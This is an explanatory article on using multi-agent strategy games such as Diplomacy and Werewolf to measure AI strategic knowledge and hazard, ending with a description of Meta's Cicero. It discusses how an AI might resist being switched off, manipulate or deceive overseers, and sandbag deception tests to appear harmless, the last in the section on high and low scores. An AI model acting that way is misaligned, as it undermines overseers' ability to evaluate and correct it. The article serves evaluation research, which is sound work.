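# Multi-agent strategy games as tests of strategic knowledge in AI systems

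## Strategic knowledge, the games, and how play is scored

Multi-agent strategy games are games in which several players, whose aims conflict at least in part, choose their actions knowing that the others are choosing too. Chess has two players and no hidden information. Diplomacy, Werewolf and the bargaining games that economists study add private information, conversation and the chance to lie. AI researchers have long used games to measure progress because games have fixed rules and clear results. In the 2020s they began having language models (systems that learn from large bodies of text to produce more text) play games that involve conversation. In 2022 Meta's Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program, played Diplomacy online against people. In August 2025 Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle opened Game Arena, a public platform on which general-purpose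 models play one another. The platform started with chess and added Werewolf and poker in February 2026.

Part of the interest in these games comes from AI safety. A Diplomacy player has to plan, negotiate, read the other players and sometimes deceive them, and an AI system would need much the same skills to get its way among people and institutions. Some researchers therefore treat a game score as a measure of dangerous knowledge. Others suspect that it measures little besides skill at the game, and would rather test planning, negotiation and the other skills separately.

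### Strategic knowledge and strategic hazard

Strategic knowledge is a system's knowledge of how to get its way among other agents who respond to it, and its ability to do so. It includes anticipating, bargaining, persuading, deceiving and planning against opposition. Strategic hazard is the harm the system could do in the real world by using that knowledge.

Technical knowledge can also be dangerous. Someone who knows how to design a pathogen could start an epidemic or work on a vaccine, which is why people call such knowledge "dual-use". Unlike a laboratory protocol, a plan to swing a committee's vote or keep an overseer from noticing something works only if other people react as the planner expects, and those people may have plans of their own. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers both kinds of danger. According to a summary by CSET, a policy research centre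 at Georgetown University, the code requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive cyber operations; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first two depend mostly on technical knowledge and the last two much more on strategic knowledge, though the categories overlap, since many hacks begin with a persuasive email.

Two definitions from the safety literature each cover part of strategic knowledge. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) defines "strategic awareness" as basing plans on models of the world that are broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. His rough check is whether the system could say, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop humans from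 switching it off, and whether it uses the same models when it plans. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, fails this check because, although it plans, it has no model of anything beyond the board.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the term "strategic competence" for the ability to foresee how other agents will respond, allocate resources, and revise a plan when the first moves fail. It separates this from technical problem-solving but allows that the two may overlap. Strategic competence concerns how well a system copes with opposition, whereas Carlsmith's "strategic awareness" concerns what it understands about power. AlphaGo has some strategic competence within Go but no strategic awareness. A Diplomacy champion could conceivably be similar, superb against opponents in the game but ignorant of how a ministry or a company works. Its skill might instead carry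 over outside the game, and a game score alone cannot show which is true.

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, hazard depends not only on a system's knowledge but also on its autonomy, its access to tools and people, and how long it can keep running. They add that some disasters require no strategic competence, because an error can have large consequences without any planning against anybody.

### Why a test of ignorance would be useful

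One reason to measure strategic knowledge is that developers want to know how dangerous a general model is before they release it. A less familiar reason is that some proposals would make AI safe by restricting what it knows. Such a system might be an expert in chemistry or theorem proving but would not know how to manipulate people or escape their control.

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that an AI system can be harder to oversee if it has a human model, which is roughly anything in the system that represents what people prefer, approve of or do. Suppose a very capable system designs a transit network for a city, and the engineers who check the designs approve of them. If the system has no model of people, the engineers' approval is fair evidence that the designs are good. If it has one, it may have found designs that suit the engineers' judgement rather than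 the city, so their approval is a less independent check. A good psychological model of humans also makes it easier for a system to do things nobody asked for, such as hiding its actions, breaking into secured computers and deceiving its overseers. The paper adds that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a modest bug might turn modelling into manipulation.

*HumanLLM* (2026) describes models trained to reproduce human cognitive patterns, including deference to authority, reciprocity and conformity. It warns that a model that simulates these patterns faithfully is also more capable of social engineering, and advises against using such a model for automated negotiation or political messaging.

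Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a concrete version called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it was not thinking about anything else. Such a model should be much less able to trick people. However, it could not help with research on aligning other AI systems to human wishes, because its safety would depend on its not thinking about humans. It might also build another model that thinks about more than science. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that it is hard to specify a useful task without referring to people, and that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them.

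A modified version of the idea survives in the work of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into the actions open to a system, its pursuit of goals, and its intelligence, which includes its knowledge. They argue that removing any one of these would avert most kinds of loss of control, and they count narrow training as a way to limit knowledge. Their main design, Scientist AI, instead removes the goals and restricts the actions while keeping a broad understanding of the world. In a later and more formal treatment, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that an honest predictor models other agents' planning and deception. A high score on a test of strategic knowledge would therefore invalidate the safety case for a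 STEM AI but not for a Scientist AI.

Developers already try to restrict technical knowledge. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes removing harmful material from training data as promising, and perhaps more effective against complex harms, such as help with weapons, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data. The filtered model was more than ten times as resistant to learning the material later as models treated with methods applied after training. "Unlearning", which suppresses knowledge a model already has, can make models substantially safer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but researchers have struggled to make the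 suppression withstand attempts to undo it.

Strategic knowledge looks harder to filter out than virology, because bluffing, flattery and bad faith turn up in novels, court reports, history books and office email. A filter that caught all of it would probably leave little human writing behind. Any claim to have produced a strategically ignorant system would need checking. The dangerous error in that check would be to miss an ability the system has, whereas in most tests the embarrassing error is to credit a system with an ability it lacks. The test must therefore ensure that a low score means the knowledge is absent, and not that the system declined to show it or never met a situation that called for it.

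### Three kinds of game

Diplomacy, a board game from the 1950s, puts seven players in charge of the European powers of 1901. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which maintains one army or fleet. A player who holds 18 of them wins, though the surviving players may also agree to a draw. There are no dice, and all units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended region succeeds only with support from other units, which may belong to another player. In full-press Diplomacy, players can exchange private messages freely before each round of moves, while in no-press Diplomacy they can signal their intentions only through their moves. In both versions, players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Promises are not binding, and the best time to betray an ally tends to be when the ally is trusting enough to leave a border undefended. The game requires players to plan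 over many turns, persuade others, and judge how long another player's interests will match their own.

Werewolf is a hidden-role, or social-deduction, game in which some players secretly belong to an opposing side and the rest try to find them. The werewolves know one another and choose a villager to eliminate each night. Each day, all the surviving players debate and vote to eliminate someone they suspect. In most versions, one villager is the seer, who learns one player's true side every night but has to persuade the others to believe it. A werewolf can also claim to be the seer. The villagers win by removing every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the villagers. Werewolves need to lie consistently over several rounds, while villagers need to notice inconsistencies, such as votes that do not fit a player's claims, and persuade the others.

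Bargaining games are smaller. In one common form, two players divide two books, a hat and three balls, and each knows only what the items are worth to itself. Suppose a book is worth 1 point to Ann, the hat 2 and each ball 2, while to Ben a book is worth 4, the hat 2 and the balls nothing. They exchange messages and propose splits, and both score zero if they fail to agree. If Ann takes the hat and the balls and Ben takes the books, each scores 8. The reverse split gives each of them 2. Good players work out what the other side values and find a split that benefits both. They may also misrepresent their own values. For example, Ann can pretend to want the books and then offer to give them up in return for the hat.

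### Whole-game tests, separate tests, and what a system tends to do

A whole-game test, such as Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard, scores complete play of a game that needs several skills together. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) presents Werewolf as both a test of communication and negotiation and a safe place to study deception, since every model must play the deceiver as well as the truth-seeker. A separate test, or decomposed test, measures one component skill alone. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want. The model reads a fictional conversation and answers questions about what each speaker believes. For example, one speaker might leave the room before the others change the meeting place, and the model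 would be asked where the absent speaker will go. In Werewolf, the model would also have to use the absent player's ignorance in its play.

In a whole-game test, a model's result also depends on the harness, the software that shows it the game, prompts it and turns its replies into moves. A model can assess the position correctly and still lose because it wrote its move in the wrong format. Separate tests can have the same problem. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required specific output formats, which can themselves be difficult for models.

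Both sorts of test depend on the distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For safety, the propensity of most interest is the one a system shows when nobody tells it how to behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) notes that the two can mask each other, so a system with excellent communication skills and little inclination to manipulate may do badly at persuasion tasks. It adds that more capability always helps, while a propensity can be too strong or too weak. In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a timid system takes the $10 and a reckless one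 gambles on the $500, and neither mistake is due to bad arithmetic. The paper therefore assigns each question a range of propensity within which a system is likely to succeed, instead of a single difficulty threshold. Capabilities and propensities together predicted the systems' performance better than either did alone.

In a game, the instructions supply the goal and the rules permit lying, so a successful lie by a model playing a werewolf is good evidence of capability but weak evidence of propensity. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) makes a related distinction between competence, which is having a capability, and performance, which is showing it. The record of a game shows only performance, so a model that lies poorly may be unable to lie well or merely unwilling, and it will get the same score either way.

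### From play to a number

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of games that a player wins. It needs to be compared with a baseline, which depends on the game. An average player wins half the time in a two-player game, but seven equally good Diplomacy players each win about one decisive game in seven, or 14%. In Werewolf, the two sides rarely have even chances, so a player's results as a werewolf and as a villager are more informative when reported separately. A win rate alone also does not account for who the opponents were.

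The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, corrects for the opponents. It gives every player a positive strength, *s*, and sets the probability that A beats B at

s_A / (s_A + s_B).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded results most probable. The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, puts the same curve on a more convenient scale. If R_A and R_B are the two ratings, then

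P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If A is rated 200 points above B, A should win about 76% of the time, because 1/(1 + 10^(−200/400)) is about 0.76. A gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or about 91%. The original Elo system updates ratings after every game by a fixed constant times the difference between the result and the expected result. With a constant of 32, the favourite in the 200-point example gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the games at once, so their order makes no difference, which suits models that do not change between games.

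Chance makes ratings imprecise even after 100 games. If A wins 76 of them, the usual 95% interval for its true win rate is about 68% to 84%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 130 to 290 points. According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* (2025), Game Arena's chess leaderboard uses more than a hundred matches between every pair of models, which is roughly the number needed to tell apart players who are not close in strength. Long games in which seven models talk to each other cost far more to run.

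A rating is also relative to the pool of opponents. The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everybody would change no prediction, and 1,600 in one pool has no fixed relation to 1,600 in another. The mix of players in the pool also affects ratings. If A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, each wins half its games and all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even contest for every pair. Adding three copies of B raises A's win rate from one half to four fifths, although A plays exactly as before. Cycles like this are a real possibility in games where a style of bluffing works on some opponents and not on others.

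Even when AI systems take a test separately, their scores can depend on which other systems took it. As Romero-Alvarado and colleagues explain, a common statistical method for scoring exams uses a curve similar to the one for rating players, with question difficulty in place of opponent strength, and estimates abilities and difficulties together from the results of whichever systems took the test. Newer methods remove this dependence by having a language model rate each question's difficulty against a written scale. Opponents in a game are harder to grade this way. Google considers it a strength of games that they get harder as the opponents improve, so models never exhaust the test. This dependence on opponents is a problem for judging hazard, because a model can earn the top rating by being the least bad liar in a pool of very bad ones, and the rating does not measure whether it could deceive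 a person.

Validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score means what the test's makers say it means. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is said to measure. Convergent validity is the degree to which its scores agree with those of other tests of the same quality, as Werewolf and Diplomacy scores should if both reflect strategic knowledge. Discriminant validity is the degree to which its scores are independent of scores on tests of different qualities, such as arithmetic or the ability to follow formatting instructions. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts behaviour outside the test. Evidence of validity is often missing. Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any for the construct validity of their benchmark. For strategic hazard, predictive validity is the hardest of the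 four to establish, because the outcome being forecast is a harm that nobody wants to let happen.

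## Theory: three views of what a game score can show

Researchers have no such harms to check scores against, so they have had to argue about what a game score could show in principle. Their arguments support three views: that whole games are the better test, that separate tests are better, and that games measure only skill at games.

### The case for whole games

Strategic skills do the most harm when combined. A lie in Diplomacy gains the liar little unless their armies are in position to exploit it. A system might invent plausible lies, plan campaigns and infer beliefs well when asked to do each separately, but still fail to do all three at once against opponents who are watching for tricks.

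In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) present a harness that lets any language model play full-press Diplomacy. They object that traditional benchmarks often test "isolated skills rather than the dynamic integration of multiple capabilities". They also think Diplomacy is too open-ended for a model to win by remembering its training data. When Google launched Game Arena, it put more weight on opposition, since a player must plan, reason and adapt "against an intelligent opponent". Kelly adds that chess players can see the whole board, whereas people usually make decisions without knowing all the facts, which is why the platform added Werewolf and poker.

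Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *GAMEBENCH*, explicitly linked strategic reasoning to danger. Their benchmark uses nine lesser-known board, card and social-deduction games, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played each other, a program that moves at random, and a person. They described strategic reasoning as pursuing an objective when other people's interests may diverge from one's own and their incentives may be partly unknown. In an appendix, they called it "a dangerous capability for an AI agent to have", especially if the agent works autonomously, and suggested that higher scores could correlate with a higher risk of harm. They acknowledged that a careless or malicious developer could use the benchmark to train a more dangerous model, but judged the warning worth that risk while a few large laboratories controlled most development.

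*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026) describes how a developer who builds AI for governments turned from a quiz to whole games. The quiz had 3,497 multiple-choice questions about British legislation, parliamentary procedure and government guidance. Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small open model from Google, scored 94% without any preparation, and GPT-5 scored 99.26%. The developer decided that the quiz measured recall, and built an interface through which models could play Civilization VI, a strategy game with hundreds of turns and six ways to win. This is good evidence against that quiz but weaker evidence against separate tests in general, because the developer could also have written a test in which a model had to use parliamentary procedure to get a bill passed.

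The case for whole games also assumes that playing a game resembles solving real problems, which its defenders mostly assert rather than show. Google calls the thinking in a game "analogous" to the thinking needed for hard problems in science and business. That may be true, but a game measures hazard well only if it combines the skills in roughly the way a harmful project would.

### The case for separate tests

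A single score for a whole game does not show which skill produced it. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed measured something defined as a composite of several abilities. They recommend measuring each ability separately, but they accept that combining measures can be useful where no single measure is adequate.

According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), psychologists consider it "not good practice" to design a test directly for something as complex as reasoning, because the test will probably leave out part of it. They test narrow tasks first and build up from there.

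Chess shows why results can be a poor guide to the skills behind them. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) reviewed 84 groups of chess studies covering people, chess engines and language models. They divide strategic reasoning into nine stages, from representing the board correctly, through finding and calculating candidate moves, to explaining a choice and judging one's own confidence. They write, "Selecting a strong move is not necessarily evidence of strategic planning". A player may instead recognise the position. The difference matters for hazard because a system that plans might have a great deal to offer in an unfamiliar conflict, where one that relies on recognising good moves from millions of recorded games has little.

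Separate scores also suit the decisions developers have to make. A rule such as "do not release a model that persuades people more often than a trained negotiator does" requires a persuasion score with a fixed meaning, which a rating relative to a pool of other models cannot provide. A developer who wants to remove a model's skill at manipulation first needs to know whether the model has that skill or merely plans well, and afterwards needs to check that the skill is gone and that useful abilities remain.

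The two camps differ less in practice than in their arguments. Costarelli and colleagues found that a single game, Sea Battle, had distorted GPT-4's overall rating, and proposed scoring agents separately on the six kinds of reasoning that their games involve, such as social deduction and cooperation. Game Arena already separates skills to some extent, using chess to test planning, Werewolf to test social deduction and poker to test risk. But researchers have not agreed on which skills matter or how to combine the separate scores.

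### The case that games measure game skill

ARC Prize, a foundation that sets puzzles for AI systems, says that "measuring task-specific skill is not a good proxy for intelligence". Its co-founder, the AI researcher François Chollet, argued in 2019 that a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a chosen task by supplying enough prior knowledge or training data, so that skill is poor evidence of how the system would handle a different task. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it has not prepared for.

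Even a test built on this principle can resemble material a model has trained on. Chollet's first puzzles showed a few pairs of coloured grids and asked for the rule that turned one into the other, and the foundation kept the official test puzzles private. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's account of its newest test, reports that the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The model had therefore probably seen a lot of similar material in training. Diplomacy and poker are far more exposed to this problem, because people have written about how to win them for decades. Costarelli and colleagues avoided games with published strategy guides or dedicated strategy forums for this reason.

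Chollet's target is claims about intelligence. Sceptics about strategic hazard can add several objections of their own:

- A game has closed rules. A Diplomacy player cannot forge a document, hire an accomplice or ring a journalist, and much real strategy consists of finding options that nobody listed.
- The game supplies the goal and the payoffs. A player knows that 18 supply centres win, whereas someone trying to gain influence in a ministry has to work out what is worth having and may never learn how well the attempt is going.
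- Everyone at the table expects lies. This could make a game score too low as a guide to hazard, because colleagues who assume good faith are easier to fool than Werewolf players.

Where a skill came from matters for measuring intelligence, but a model that learned to manipulate people from ten million recorded conversations would be dangerous however inefficiently it had learned. The hazard depends on whether a skill gained through extensive training still works outside the game.

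Chollet's own tests are open to a version of his objection. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The foundation's newest test itself uses short, unfamiliar games on a coloured grid, and the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. So the sceptics object mainly to familiar games with stated goals, and a strategy game could in principle meet some of their demands.

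### An invented example

The following numbers and formulas are invented. Suppose that a game rewards two skills, each measured from 0 to 1, according to the formula

game score = 0.8 × tactics + 0.2 × persuasion.

Hazard in the world follows a different formula,

hazard = tactics × persuasion,

because a system that plans well but persuades nobody gets nowhere, and neither does one that talks people into a hopeless plan.

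| System | Tactics | Persuasion | Game score | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

A beats B in the game, but B is three times as hazardous, so a developer who withheld the better player and released the other would release the more hazardous one. The error comes from how the score is weighted. A scores higher than B only when tactics make up more than 70% of the score, and someone who sees only the final scores cannot tell what the weights are.

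Separate tests would give the right answer here if the developer knows to multiply the results. Averaging, which is more common, can rank the less hazardous system higher. A system that scores 0.95 for tactics and 0.1 for persuasion averages 0.525, slightly more than a system that scores 0.5 for both, but its hazard is 0.095, compared with 0.25 for the other.

System C scores 0.9 on both separate tests. Multiplying the scores gives a hazard of 0.81, the highest of all. But C cannot combine the two skills. When it negotiates, it loses track of its plan and makes promises that the plan rules out. Its real hazard is therefore well below the 0.81 calculated from the separate tests. A game that required both skills at once would reveal the problem.

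Overrating C is the less dangerous mistake, since it leads to too much caution. The rating may also soon become more accurate, because if C's only problem is that it loses track of its plan, somebody could attach a simple program that repeats the plan to it. The hazard would then approach what the separate scores implied.

### From a score to a claim about the world

Choosing between these formulas requires evidence from outside the game, and psychologists have spent decades working out what kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt their validity theory to AI benchmarks. On the account they adopt, validity belongs to the conclusion that somebody draws from a score. They write this as

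M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the inference. The more ambitious the inference, the more assumptions it requires, and each of them needs its own support. Take the claim that a model's high Werewolf rating shows it could deceive the staff of a real organisation.

The claim requires generalisation, meaning that the rating would hold over further games of the same kind. The test material must therefore be independent of the model, representative and large enough. Training the model on transcripts of the same tournament would violate independence.

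The next requirement is extrapolation from one test to other tests of the same ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the example of ImageNet, a benchmark on which models label photographs. When researchers rebuilt it with new photographs collected in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better much more securely than claims about how good any model is. A ranking alone would not be enough to assess hazard, since a decision about release usually depends on whether any of the models is dangerous enough to matter.

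Conceptualisation is the step from a group of tests to the ability as theory defines it, and it depends more on argument than on data. For Werewolf, someone would have to argue that lying to players who know there are liars among them has the essential features of lying to people who suspect nothing.

An ability that nobody can observe directly also needs a theory of what it is and how it relates to other abilities. Freiesleben recommends a "nomological network", an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. The network is a set of stated relations among abilities and their measures, and these relations give each ability its meaning. Researchers draw up the network before writing any tests. They then build a test for each narrow task, combine the results into scores for broader abilities, and check whether the scores correlate as the network implies. In the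 standard theory of human cognitive abilities, for example, reasoning should correlate with working memory. If a model scores very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either a test is bad or the theory does not fit language models. There is no simple rule for deciding which, though Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first, because AI benchmark design is still immature.

A network for strategic knowledge might link skill at inferring beliefs to success at both telling and detecting lies, and link all three to better results in bargaining. In such a network, none of these might depend much on writing moves in the correct format. The network would also need a link to something outside the tests, such as results in negotiations with people.

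The psychologist Denny Borsboom rejects this approach. He argues that a test is valid only if the attribute exists and causes the scores, and that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben replies that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess an attribute such as reasoning, and that researchers who study models' internal workings have so far explained mostly narrow behaviours. He adds that a common cause should produce systematic correlations, so their absence counts against a test on either account. The network is therefore useful for ruling tests out, but less useful for showing that they are valid, because a model that is better at nearly everything will produce many of the expected correlations whether or not the theory is right.

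### High scores and low scores

A high score is more informative than a low one, because a low score has many more possible explanations. A system that consistently beats competent opponents has some ability that wins the game, though that ability may be narrow or consist largely of memorised strategy.

A game score can also reflect a poor harness. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run* describes a Civilization game in which a model playing India built up its science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The model had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them, but the harness showed it only what it asked for, whereas a person would have seen notices on the screen. How much to blame the harness is debatable, since real rivals do not announce their plans either.

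Weak prompting can also make a model's score understate its ability. More aggressive instructions raised one small model's wins in Duffy and colleagues' Diplomacy games from three in ten to nine in ten. Judging by the overall ratings in Costarelli and colleagues' games, GPT-4 would beat the random player only about 40% of the time with a plain prompt, but about 66% of the time when asked to reason in writing before it moved. Costarelli and colleagues concluded from the models' performance on unfamiliar tasks that autonomous agents posed a low risk at the time, though they warned that better prompting and reasoning could raise it. They may have been right about those models, but GPT-4's score with the plain prompt would have been poor evidence on its own, since the same model could do much better.

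Finally, a system may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. A system that understood the purpose of a deception test and aimed to appear harmless would have a reason to lose. This is a particular problem for tests of strategic knowledge, because the systems best able to see the advantage of losing are the ones evaluators most need to identify.

Invented numbers can again illustrate the imbalance. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous skill, and the test gives a high score to 60% of models that have the skill and 5% of those that lack it. After a high score, the probability that the model has the skill is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.05), or about 92%. After a low score, it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95), or about 30%, which is poor assurance that the model lacks the skill. Repeating the test helps little if the same faulty harness or deliberate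 restraint produced the low score each time. To lower the probability after a low score to 5%, the developer would need a test that gives a high score to 95% of the models with the skill.

Low scores for every model are no more conclusive. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a 2017 competition to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, using survey data on more than 4,200 families. All 160 submitted models did badly. The best score for any outcome was 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Other researchers then interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found things that the survey had missed, so the low scores do not necessarily show that lives are unpredictable. One child with better grades than predicted had a strong circle of support outside the immediate family. If every model plays a game badly, the harness may likewise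 have left out information that would have helped them all.

A low score in a whole game is especially weak evidence that a model lacks strategic knowledge, because a player missing any one of the necessary skills may lose. A model that is very good at deception but cannot keep track of a map will do badly at Diplomacy, and its score won't reflect its skill at deception. There are fewer ways for a separate test of deception to miss that skill, although poor prompting and sandbagging can still distort the result.

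### Predictions that could fail

Each view can be tested. If whole games measure how well a model combines skills, then among models with equal scores on separate tests of those skills, those with higher game scores should be better at getting their way with people outside the game. To test this, researchers could predict the outside results from the separate scores alone, then add the game score and see whether the predictions improve. They would have to let the separate scores multiply as well as add, because otherwise the game score might appear to help only because the first prediction used the wrong formula. If the game score still did not improve the predictions, the main argument for whole games would fail.

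Defenders of separate tests should expect a model's profile of scores to show which changes to the model will affect its success. If a developer suppresses a model's skill at persuasion, its persuasion score and its success at anything that depends on persuading people should fall, while its planning should stay about the same. The view would be less plausible if the model still got its way as often as before, or if models with the same profile regularly had very different results.

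If the sceptics are right, practice at one game should improve play at that game and little else, and a new story or a small change in the rules should upset the rankings. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), models' strength at 50 computer-generated betting games agreed closely with their strength at ten card games without betting, which is some evidence against the narrowest version of this view. But all of those games had closed rules and given goals, so a sceptic can still claim that nothing carries over from games to dealings with people. In that case, game scores should be unrelated to results with people once researchers control for general ability. They need that control because a model that is better at most things will probably be better at both.

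## Diplomacy played in full: Cicero and general language models

Diplomacy is useful for studying these questions because researchers have built a system that beats people at the complete game and have measured its tactics and conversation separately. For decades, Diplomacy programs followed hand-written rules and played far worse than people. DipNet, a neural network from 2019, did much better by imitating human games, but it could play only no-press Diplomacy. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) gave no-press agents a protocol for agreeing on joint plans, which were treated as binding contracts, unlike promises in the ordinary game. Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first program to play at a human level while negotiating in ordinary English.

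### How Cicero chose its moves

With enough computing power, a program can become unbeatable at a two-player game such as heads-up poker by playing against itself. This method fails when a player needs allies, because a program trained only against itself may learn habits that people find baffling. One earlier self-play program was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) therefore used records of human play to guide Cicero's planning. The records covered 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversation, with nearly 13 million messages in all.

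Cicero began each plan by estimating what a person in each player's position would do, given the board and the messages so far. These estimates, which Bakhtin and colleagues call the anchor policy, came from a model that imitated the recorded games. Imitation alone is unreliable. A model may learn that friendly moves follow friendly talk, for instance, and go on trusting a neighbour who has every reason to attack. Cicero therefore adjusted the estimates with a planning method called piKL, which assumes that each player wants a good result but also tends to behave as people usually do. Player *i* chooses a policy π_i, which is a probability for each possible set of orders, to maximise

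U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ · D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

Here u_i is the player's expected result given everyone else's policies (π_−i), τ_i is the anchor policy, and D_KL measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor. The constant λ sets the price of unusual behaviour. For a fixed guess about the other players, the best policy gives each set of orders *a* a probability proportional to

τ_i(a) · exp(Q_i(a)/λ),

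where Q_i(a) is the expected result of playing *a*. Cicero computed this for each player, used the answers to revise the expected results, and repeated the process, averaging its predictions as it went.

As an invented example, suppose Italy has promised to support Austria. Based on the conversation, there is an 80% chance that Italy will keep its word and a 20% chance that it will attack instead. Keeping the promise is worth 0.30 to Italy, and attacking is worth 0.40. The predicted chance of an attack is about 22% if λ is 1, close to the original 20%. It rises to about 40% if λ is 0.1 and about 97% if λ is 0.02. Cicero doubted a promise more when the other player had more to gain by breaking it, but it did not try to judge during play whether a message was a lie.

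Diplomacy conversations are private, so each player knows different things. If Cicero and Germany are planning an attack on England, England's orders will not reflect the plan. Cicero therefore predicted each player's orders using only the messages it had exchanged with that player. The other players might also be coordinating privately with each other, so Cicero sampled 1,000 combinations of their orders and gave more weight to those in which the orders fitted together the way allies' orders tend to.

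Cicero then chose the orders with the best expected result against these predictions, with a penalty for orders that would be unusual given its own conversations. It used a lower λ for itself than for the other players, so it predicted that people would follow their conversations more closely than it followed its own. The expected results came from a value function, a network that estimates how well each player will end up from a given position. Cicero learned this function by playing against itself, using piKL to keep its play close to human habits.

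In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England, and its moves depended on which reply England gave. When England agreed and asked France to pull back its fleet, Cicero did so and began moving its armies away from the coast. When England replied that it could not trust France, Cicero left its armies on the coast and attacked with the fleet. When England demanded that Cicero also vacate two provinces, which would have left Cicero too exposed, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies in place.

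### How Cicero wrote its messages

A language model that only imitates Diplomacy players will write plausible messages unrelated to its plan. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained Cicero's language model to write each message from an "intent", a set of moves for the sender and the recipient. If the intent had Cicero moving into Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the model might ask for that support.

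This training needed an intent for every recorded message. Players lie and change their minds, so the orders they eventually gave were poor labels. Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained a second model on conversations that appeared truthful and used it to infer the moves each message implied, as if the conversation had ended there. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

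During play, the planner supplied the intents. Cicero's own part of an intent was the set of orders it planned to give that turn. The recipient's part was the set of orders that was best for Cicero among those the recipient might plausibly agree to. A typical message therefore described Cicero's current plan honestly and suggested moves that would benefit Cicero. Any moves for later turns came from a model that imitated people, not from the planner.

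Several filters then checked each draft:

- Sixteen classifiers looked for nonsense, such as contradictions and invented facts. Together they caught 83% of the nonsensical messages in a small test.
- Another filter removed messages that did not fit the intended moves. It caught 65% of these and discarded 24% of all messages.
- A third estimated how the other players would respond to a message, and blocked messages that would make Cicero's plan less valuable. This kept Cicero from telling its victims where it was about to attack.

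Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest version. So a message that was true when Cicero sent it could be false by the time orders were due.

Experts rated messages written for 126 positions to check what the intents contributed. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a version of the language model that saw neither the intents nor the board. They rated 37% of Cicero's messages as better than an average person's, compared with 21% for the other version.

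### The league result

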